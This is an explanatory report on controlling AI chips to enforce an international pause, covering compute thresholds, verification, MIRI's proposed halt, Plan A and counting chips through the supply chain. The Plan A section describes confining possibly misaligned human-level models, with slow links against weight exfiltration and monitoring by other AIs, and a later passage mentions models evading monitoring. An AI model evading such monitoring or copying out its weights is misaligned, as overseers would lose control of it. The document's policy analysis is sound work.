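# Controlling AI chips to enforce an international AI agreement: tracking, treaty-compliant hardware and the feasibility of a global pause

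## AI chips and arms control: the background

An AI chip is a processor built for artificial-intelligence work in data centres. The best-known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. Developers train the most capable AI models on many thousands of these chips, and they need many more to serve the models to customers. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed that governments control the chips to enforce an international agreement on AI. Some want a pause, meaning a temporary stop to developing more capable AI. Others want a halt with no set end, or a slowdown in which capability rises at an agreed pace. They worry that companies and states racing one another will build systems that nobody can control, or that malicious people can use to cause mass harm.

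### How chips make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for good weights. A language model is trained by predicting each next word in passages of text. The chips compute the prediction, compare it with the actual word, and calculate what small change to each weight would have reduced the error. They apply those changes and repeat the process on the next batch of text, through trillions of words. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, but there is far too much of it for one machine, so developers split it across a cluster of chips that exchange intermediate results over fast cables throughout the training run.

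The finished weights fit in a computer file. Running the model on new input, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation than training it. A few dozen chips might have been enough to run one copy of a leading model in 2024. But popular services run many copies, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that inference already took up most of the world's AI computing. Because the same chips do both jobs, a government that wants to stop new training while people go on using existing models has to be able to distinguish training from inference.

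Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while the speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would need about two weeks for 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly five months for 10²⁶.

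Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a conversion in which a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It also cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

Proposals to build controls into chips rely on firmware and digital signatures. Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls its hardware, and it runs before any user's program. A digital signature shows who issued a piece of software and that nobody has altered it since. The issuer creates the signature from the file and a secret number called the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing one character of the file makes the check fail, and the public key does not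 help anyone forge a new signature. A manufacturer can build a public key into a chip so that the chip starts only firmware with a valid signature, which is called secure boot.

### Why compute

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues were the first to make the full case for governing AI through compute, partly on the grounds that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more of it. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. The computing power that chips provided per dollar took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips.

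The rest of the case is practical. Compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other ingredients.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, networking and storage, and needs a large industrial building, a power connection and usually several permits. Owners could still put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing.

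AI chips are excludable, meaning that their holders can keep others from using them. Anyone without a chip must rent time on one, and the holder can end that access. A chip busy with one job is also unavailable for another, unlike an idea or a file, which many people can use at once.

Computing power is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a measurable speed, memory and communication bandwidth. There is no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team.

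TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

Sastry and colleagues rated the ingredients of AI, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on all four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
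| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, but the gap between compute and the rest clearly arises because data, algorithms and weights are information, which people can copy very easily. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Weights are the hardest to control because they contain the result of the training computation. Someone who downloads or steals them skips the training run and needs comparatively few chips to run a copy, so the copy is very hard to find. Control over chips is therefore most effective before a dangerous model exists. Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulating the use of AI cannot by itself prevent the worst harms, and that governments also need some control over its development.

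*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party. It therefore rejects inspecting the models themselves for now. Instead, it turns to compute, for much the same reasons as the 2024 paper.

The main objection to controlling compute is that it is only a proxy for what a model can do. Researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same capability with less computation, and some specialised models could be dangerous without needing much. Sastry and colleagues accept both points. They suggest that controls on compute may affect when a capability becomes available, and to whom, rather than whether it ever does. This is a serious weakness for a permanent ban, but less of a problem for a pause unless the pause is long.

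### What verification means

In arms control, verification means checking whether the other parties are doing what they promised. It lets governments detect and deter violations, and lets those that comply demonstrate their compliance. Wasil and colleagues call for warning signs reliable enough that a violation is very likely to be detected, and early enough that this happens before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

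Verification usually starts with a declaration, which is a state's own report of what it has and where. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that even false declarations are useful, because a detailed lie is easier to expose than a vague one. His example is missiles, but the same reasoning applies to chips. If a government reports only a national total, a rival must know about most of its data centres to prove the figure wrong, whereas a visit to a single site may be enough if the government reports the number at each one.

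Inspectors visit the declared sites to count and measure, and some treaties also allow challenge inspections almost anywhere in the country. Governments supplement inspections with their own intelligence, which comes from spies, informants and "national technical means", the arms-control term for satellites, radar and other sensors that a state can operate without the other side's permission. Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods for AI, which differ in whose cooperation they need. A state can use five of them alone, including satellite imagery and the analysis of customs records. Three are inspections, which require the suspected state to grant access. The last two depend on chips with special features and therefore need the manufacturers' cooperation.

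The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of checking them.

Nuclear safeguards combine declarations with inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors check these declarations against what is in the facilities by counting items, weighing containers and taking radiation readings. They leave seals and cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again at the next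 inspection. They make quick, rough checks of many containers to catch large thefts from a few, and measure a random sample precisely to catch small thefts from many.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount needed for one weapon, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope U-235. It inspects often enough to discover a diversion before the state could finish building the weapon, which typically means every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For highly enriched uranium the goal is one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that July. Critics say that a competent state could make a weapon with much less material, and that modern enrichment plants work faster than the timetable assumes.

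Iraq's secret nuclear programme exposed a different flaw, which was that inspectors could check what a state had declared and still miss what it had hidden. After the Gulf War of 1991, governments learned that Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons, partly in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting. The inspectors had been checking declared material at declared sites, as their mandate required. In response, the IAEA negotiated agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit almost any location in the states that accept them. Even with these powers, Baker concludes, the agency relies on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look.

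For an AI agreement, the time that matters is how long a secret project takes to produce a model that the agreement was meant to prevent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds, in an economic model of a pause, that a secret project catches up with the frozen frontier sooner if the stock of compute keeps growing during the pause. The other parties then have less time to respond, so a detection system that was fast enough in the first year might be too slow in the third.

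### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium. Both are expensive industrial processes that use hard-to-make equipment to turn an input into something with safe and harmful uses. Strictly, the chip corresponds to the centrifuge and the data to the uranium. Chips have one advantage for a regulator, because some steps in their production have only one manufacturer. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states.

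AI chips are ordinary civilian goods. A state has few reasons to enrich uranium to a high level, but the same rack of chips can answer customers' questions, translate documents or train a forbidden model. There are also far more chips than nuclear sites. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states with more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, whereas there are 20 million AI chips. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, since large data centres hold chips by the thousand and inspectors can visit a building rather than each chip. It is fairer for smaller lots scattered among many owners.

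The main difference between AI chips and nuclear material is that nobody can see from outside what a chip is doing. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can pick it up at a border, and enrichment scatters particles that an inspector can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth. Chips leave no such trace, and although a power meter can show that they are working hard, it cannot by itself show what they are computing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the more general point that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no accepted equivalent.

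Nuclear arms control also has no counterpart to leaked model weights, which are ready to run. A stolen bomb design is of limited use to someone without uranium or plutonium.

Ansari nevertheless thinks the nuclear standard of proof should apply to AI agreements. An IAEA seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't stop a state from opening it. He argues that hardware for AI agreements should be designed to reveal tampering in the same way, since no chip can resist every attack by a determined state.

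### The tasks in order

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the technical work into three problems: tracking new chips into monitored facilities, finding the existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that monitored chips are not breaking the rules. Their division also explains why new chips come early in the sequence. Once no new chip can escape monitoring, the search for hidden ones concerns a fixed stock left over from before the agreement. With the political steps added, and supposing that governments want an agreement at all, they would have to:

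1. Decide what to limit, for example the total FLOP in a training run or the number of chips in one place, and set the compute threshold above which the rules apply.
2. Bring newly made chips under control at the factory.
3. Establish where the chips already sold have gone, and keep checking that they stay there.
4. Reconcile those records with the number of chips ever made, and look for hidden compute, the chips that someone is holding outside monitoring in breach of the agreement.
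5. Verify what the chips in declared data centres are computing, using methods that work on hardware whose designers never had a treaty in mind.
6. Design treaty-compliant chips, which run only software or kinds of work that the agreement allows, then manufacture and install enough of them to replace the old ones.
7. Respond to cheating quickly enough that the cheat gains nothing by it.

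## Choosing what an agreement limits

The published proposals range between two designs. In one, governments freeze AI near its present level until researchers know how to make more capable systems safe. In the other, governments let models improve under a shared limit and halt progress only when the models approach the level of the best human experts. The choice of design determines how much computing stays legal, and therefore how many chips inspectors must monitor and what they look for.

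### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its leaders expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no approval.

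People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as the software in self-driving cars. But nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one would gather chips into monitored facilities.

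The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is below the training compute of some models that people can already download. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be by far the worse mistake. They also want to stop development before such a model exists. If a finished model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more intrusive inspections.

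The halt could last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might want a years-long record of success in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They might also want strong controls on misuse and a single cautious development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo useful capabilities in the meantime and that the United States would lose its lead.

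Scher and colleagues leave the chips in place so that people can keep the benefits of current AI, but they accept a risk by doing so. A state that left the agreement would already have the hardware for a large training run. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories, that state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. To manage this risk, Scher and colleagues rely on fast detection and a willingness to intervene.

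The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, hosts *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which puts the same main limits into treaty language and adds procedures. A state would have to report a training run above 10²² FLOP before it began and hand over the training code. The run could go ahead if the new inspection agency did not reply or ask for more time within 30 days. The agency could later demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. A two-thirds vote of the agency's council could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine.

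### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, would let AI advance. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the group's recommendation, Plan A, as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* outlines a plan in which each country first declares its compute and the whole world temporarily stops training new models, probably under checks that allow only inference. Training resumes after long negotiations, and the leading companies have to publish their algorithms under a regime called Total Research Transparency.

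Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains its later stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Almost all AI chips move to data centres that both countries can audit. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train models there under a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted people and have the models work on alignment. The models might not be trustworthy by then, so the plan relies on confining them. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do.

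This is slow only compared with an unrestrained race. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, note that only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Alexander opposes going slower mostly because the agreement could collapse, as several nuclear treaties have, and because a state with a small hidden stock of chips would have longer to use them.

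The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four alternatives, called B, C, D and S. Plan S is MIRI's halt. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) use that name for MIRI's international agreement and recommend either it or Plan A, which they co-authored, as a lasting regime. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) groups Plans A and S as global pauses and contrasts them with plans for a world in which the race continues and the more cautious companies use whatever lead they have for safety research.

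The two camps disagree mainly about AI at roughly the level of a top human researcher. Plan A relies on such systems for most of the alignment work. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems of this kind could solve the problem quickly, and think more capable ones would be too dangerous to make. They also doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of getting honest work out of a misaligned system. Nobody has had to confine a model of that ability for years, so the most important part of Plan A's safety case is untested. But MIRI's plan also has a gap, because it depends on people making enough progress without help from such systems before the agreement fails.

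### Ceilings enforced by licence

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into the hardware, records that track each chip and its buyer, and controls on exports and production. The paper focuses more on how a pause would work than on the threshold that would trigger it. It cites 10²⁵ FLOP as a common suggestion for an initial ceiling, with closer scrutiny of anything above it. It also cites a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed of a cluster, which is about 100,000 H100s running at full capacity.

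The highest ceilings, at 10²⁷ FLOP, are in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build the institutions to handle it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, both proposals would license developers, require an authority's approval before training, and fit chips with kill switches. A ceiling of 10²⁷ is a thousand times MIRI's limit and well above the compute used to train any model from 2024, so companies could have kept increasing their training compute under it, but would have had to reduce it under MIRI's.

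The table lists these limits alongside two legal thresholds described in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Both thresholds impose duties on developers but do not ban anything.

| Proposal or law | Training forbidden above | Lower tier or other trigger | Limit on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10²² | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
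| Treaty draft (If Anyone Builds It) | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for training added to a finished model | Report in advance from 10²² | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in declared facilities |
| Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | To be set and revised by experts | 10²⁵ cited as a trigger for scrutiny | 10²⁰ FLOP per second cited for a cluster |
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licences and prior approval | Register of chip locations |
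| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licences and prior approval | Register of chip locations |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | A joint ceiling on capability, raised in steps | Publication of algorithms | Chips in jointly audited data centres |
| EU AI Act | No ban | Extra duties from 10²⁵ | None |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (2025, since withdrawn) | No ban | Requirements for "controlled models" from 10²⁶ | Separate export rules |

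### From chips to FLOP

A limit on training and a limit on clusters are two ways of controlling the same thing, and a short formula connects them:

**T = C ÷ (N × S × U)**

T is the length of the training run in seconds and C is its size in FLOP. N is the number of chips, S is the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that speed the run achieves. For an H100, S is about 10¹⁵ (the treaty draft uses 990 trillion). With U at 40 per cent, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundred times larger, takes about five years on the same chips.

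| Size of run | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 10 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 100 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 960 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 years | 9,600 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 years | 960,000 |

MIRI's limit on cluster size therefore supports its limit on training. The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could reach the monitored range of training compute in under three weeks, but would need five years to reach the forbidden range. If the ceiling were 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could ignore much larger clusters, because even a hundred thousand H100s would need most of a year to exceed it.

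These times depend on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who trained in 8 bits could roughly halve them. The treaty draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8 bits would not reduce a run's counted operations, although the run would finish sooner.

### What a count of FLOP misses

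Most research on compute thresholds concerns regulation, where a threshold determines which models officials should examine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using one as an initial filter. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, and recommends a procedure for updating it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questions whether a model's risk changes at any particular amount of compute.

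These doubts matter more for a ban than for a filter, because a ban prevents a harmless model from being trained, while a filter only makes its developer go through a review. MIRI's middle tier, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, works as a filter, and the treaty draft's exceptions for approved uses make the ban above it less strict. Neither the filter nor the exceptions help with a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

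Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be trained within MIRI's limit in a little over two years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or about two years of ordinary progress. A method unrelated to today's neural networks might need far less compute from the start.

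The simplest response is to lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would use a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit when a model matched an earlier one with less compute. Under the treaty draft, the head of the agency could change the limits immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. But a lower limit would mean having to find smaller clusters, and if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough for the training the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues think monitoring those computers might be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

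Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text. They then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but GPT-4o scores 127 on one measure of general capability and o3 scores 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning, which a limit on pre-training alone would not have covered.

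The treaty draft counts every process that adjusts a model's weights, including reinforcement learning. It also sets a tighter cap of 10²³ FLOP on training after pre-training, and applies that cap to any further training of models made before the treaty. Otherwise a developer could download DeepSeek-R1 and use another 10²⁴ FLOP to improve it. But the draft's article on training limits each run separately and has no rule for adding up a series of runs on the same model. A final treaty would have to prevent developers from using this gap to divide a large job into runs of just under 10²² FLOP, none of which needs a report.

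**Compute at run time.** Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o-series, give better answers when they compute for longer before responding. This makes a model more capable without changing its weights or adding to its training FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this as an early sign that the technology is moving away from the conditions their agreement assumes. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but less likely to be if they waited. The draft treaty's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting, so developers could keep finding better ways to run existing models. A cap on cluster speed would restrict inference as well as training, but 10²⁰ FLOP per second is a loose cap. Plan A's ceiling could in principle cover run-time gains if the examiners test models with as much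 computation as users will give them.

**Training over many sites.** A limit on total FLOP applies wherever the chips are, but inspectors may not notice a run that its owner has divided among small clusters. Sixty groups of 16 H100s, 960 chips in total, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. Slow connections between the sites would slow the training, but even at 10 per cent utilisation the run would take only four months.

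The treaty draft deals with this through its definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on a job together. The draft also forbids states to split up or rotate chips to stay under the limit. These rules make the sixty sites illegal, but the sites could still go undetected, because no inspector visits a group of 16 and the draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips that could be combined.

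### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that limits on compute will not work by themselves and that governments must also restrict research. AI becomes more capable through more computation and better algorithms, so if governments stop only one, it will advance through the other. The coalition would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, perhaps from a published list, and an unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence of forbidden work. Governments would also interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which makes restricting research more practical than it sounds.

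Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". One serious objection is that a government able to track researchers and monitor computing could use the same powers against its critics. They reply that the present course is worse, because one company could end up controlling a superintelligence, giving a handful of people unprecedented power. They add that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and multilateral control would limit abuse. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is near. Someone who expects it in fifty years would be accepting surveillance now to guard against a distant danger.

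Restrictions on algorithm research are weaker on enforcement. An algorithm can begin as one person's idea, and under MIRI's own limits a small team could test it on 16 H100s without telling anyone. Interviews and whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large programme than five people who trust one another, particularly if their government is protecting them.

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to secrecy, with companies publishing what they discover. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this because governments could learn which methods are frightening and then stop using them. But a hidden project can use the published algorithms too, and needs fewer chips as a result. Plan A's designers also try to slow algorithmic progress, and want most improvement to come from larger training runs, which auditors can see. Alexander warns that ending algorithmic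 progress altogether could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown.

### Measures other than training FLOP

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" based on how well models predict text, along with other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Text prediction is measured by pre-training loss or, in another form, perplexity, and lower scores mean better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Unlike a count of FLOP, loss reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms, which let a model predict better for the same amount of computation.

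It, too, fails to account for reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, one is that the limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3, even though GPT-4.5 scored only 137 for capability and o3 scored 149. Kaplan also warned that a company could easily worsen its loss figure without weakening the model, and that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

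Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the cheating problem with a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would catch this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Honest figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first standard among companies. It would be harder to use between rival states, because inspectors would need access to the model and its training data. For a compute limit, they can estimate the most FLOP a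 data centre could have performed from its chips and the time they ran.

Larsen and Dean would limit how companies divide their compute. Each company would report how much goes to serving customers, to safety and to research on new capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. Companies would have trouble classifying work that serves both safety and capability, and could move the compute back to capabilities research as soon as the cap ended.

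Such a cap also needs a complete account of the company's chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on AI research short of switching the chips off needs one too, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on compute that nobody is effectively monitoring.

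## Controlling new chips at the factory

A complete record of the world's AI chips is easiest to keep if it starts at the factory. Only a few companies can make these chips, and each chip spends months moving between their plants before it reaches a customer. Inspectors at those plants could count the parts that go in and the chips that come out.

### From design to server

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65 per cent of the total for the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google, which develops its TPUs with Broadcom, shipped 976,000. AMD and Amazon shipped a little over 220,000 each, and Huawei 132,000. In 2026, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Inspectors could learn from the designers' orders how many chips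 to expect from each plant, although there are no physical chips to count at the design stage.

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints AI processors onto 12-inch silicon wafers. Each wafer yields dozens of these processors, called dies. The finest patterns require ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. TSMC has roughly 90 per cent of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity. Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's revenue that the company finished about 400,000 wafers in its 3-nanometre process and 576,000 in its 5-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025. A lower number means a newer process that packs transistors more densely. Most AI chips are made with versions of the 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors at those plants could count wafers and working dies.

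High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Two Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the US firm Micron produce nearly all of it. The HBM market roughly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Micron's HBM revenue of nearly $2 billion in its fourth fiscal quarter of 2025 implies a share of a little over a fifth. Inspectors at this stage of production would count HBM stacks, and each Nvidia Blackwell chip needs eight.

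The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the dies and memory on a base with very dense wiring. Virtually all high-end AI chips use TSMC's version, called CoWoS. TSMC had capacity for 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025, and analysts expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. Packaging begins about eight weeks before a chip is sold. After the chips are tested, other companies mount them in servers, where inspectors could read each chip's serial number.

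Packaging and memory plants are the best places to count AI chips. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers. An inspector at a foundry would therefore see mostly chips for phones and other products, while almost everything in a CoWoS plant would be for AI chips.

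### Matching parts to finished chips

The MIRI agreement would monitor production from the fabrication of memory and processors until each new chip is in a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues propose that every government submit a register of the types, locations and serial numbers of its monitored chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Manufacturers could also give each chip a digital identity, which would be harder to copy than a printed number.

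A registry covers only the chips that a factory admits to making. To find others, inspectors would have to compare the records from each stage with those from the next:

| Stage | What inspectors could count | What the count should match |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines delivered, moved and scrapped | Machines at known foundries |
| Processor fabrication | Wafers started and finished, working dies | Dies arriving for packaging |
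| Memory | HBM stacks, by type | Stacks used or in storage |
| Packaging and testing | Chips that pass and chips that fail | Dies and stacks used |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers in each server | Chips that passed testing |
| Data centre | Serial numbers on arrival | Servers shipped |

If a packaging plant receives eight million HBM stacks for Blackwell chips, it should produce a million chips, minus any that fail. Inspectors would need to know which model the plant is making, because the amount of memory per chip varies. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes and its older H200 has 141, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, so the memory for one B300 is enough for two H200s.

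The easiest way to cheat is to report working chips as defective. Some loss is normal, because a packaging error can ruin both the processor and the memory attached to it. If manufacturers falsely reported 1 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output as scrap, 59,000 chips would disappear from the records. Together they would have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s, enough to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP that the MIRI agreement forbids in about three hours. The agreement would help prevent this by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

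Inspectors would also need to know how much stock existed when the agreement took effect. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of parts, unfinished products and finished goods, most of it for AI chips and reportedly including about 700,000 finished H200s. Public data is too imprecise for this. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most 90 per cent ranges is about twice the low end, because companies do not consistently disclose what they sell.

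Even an accurate count of wafers would not identify the real customer for the chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which a wafer count would have included like any others. Inspectors would have to follow dies out of the foundry and check who ordered them.

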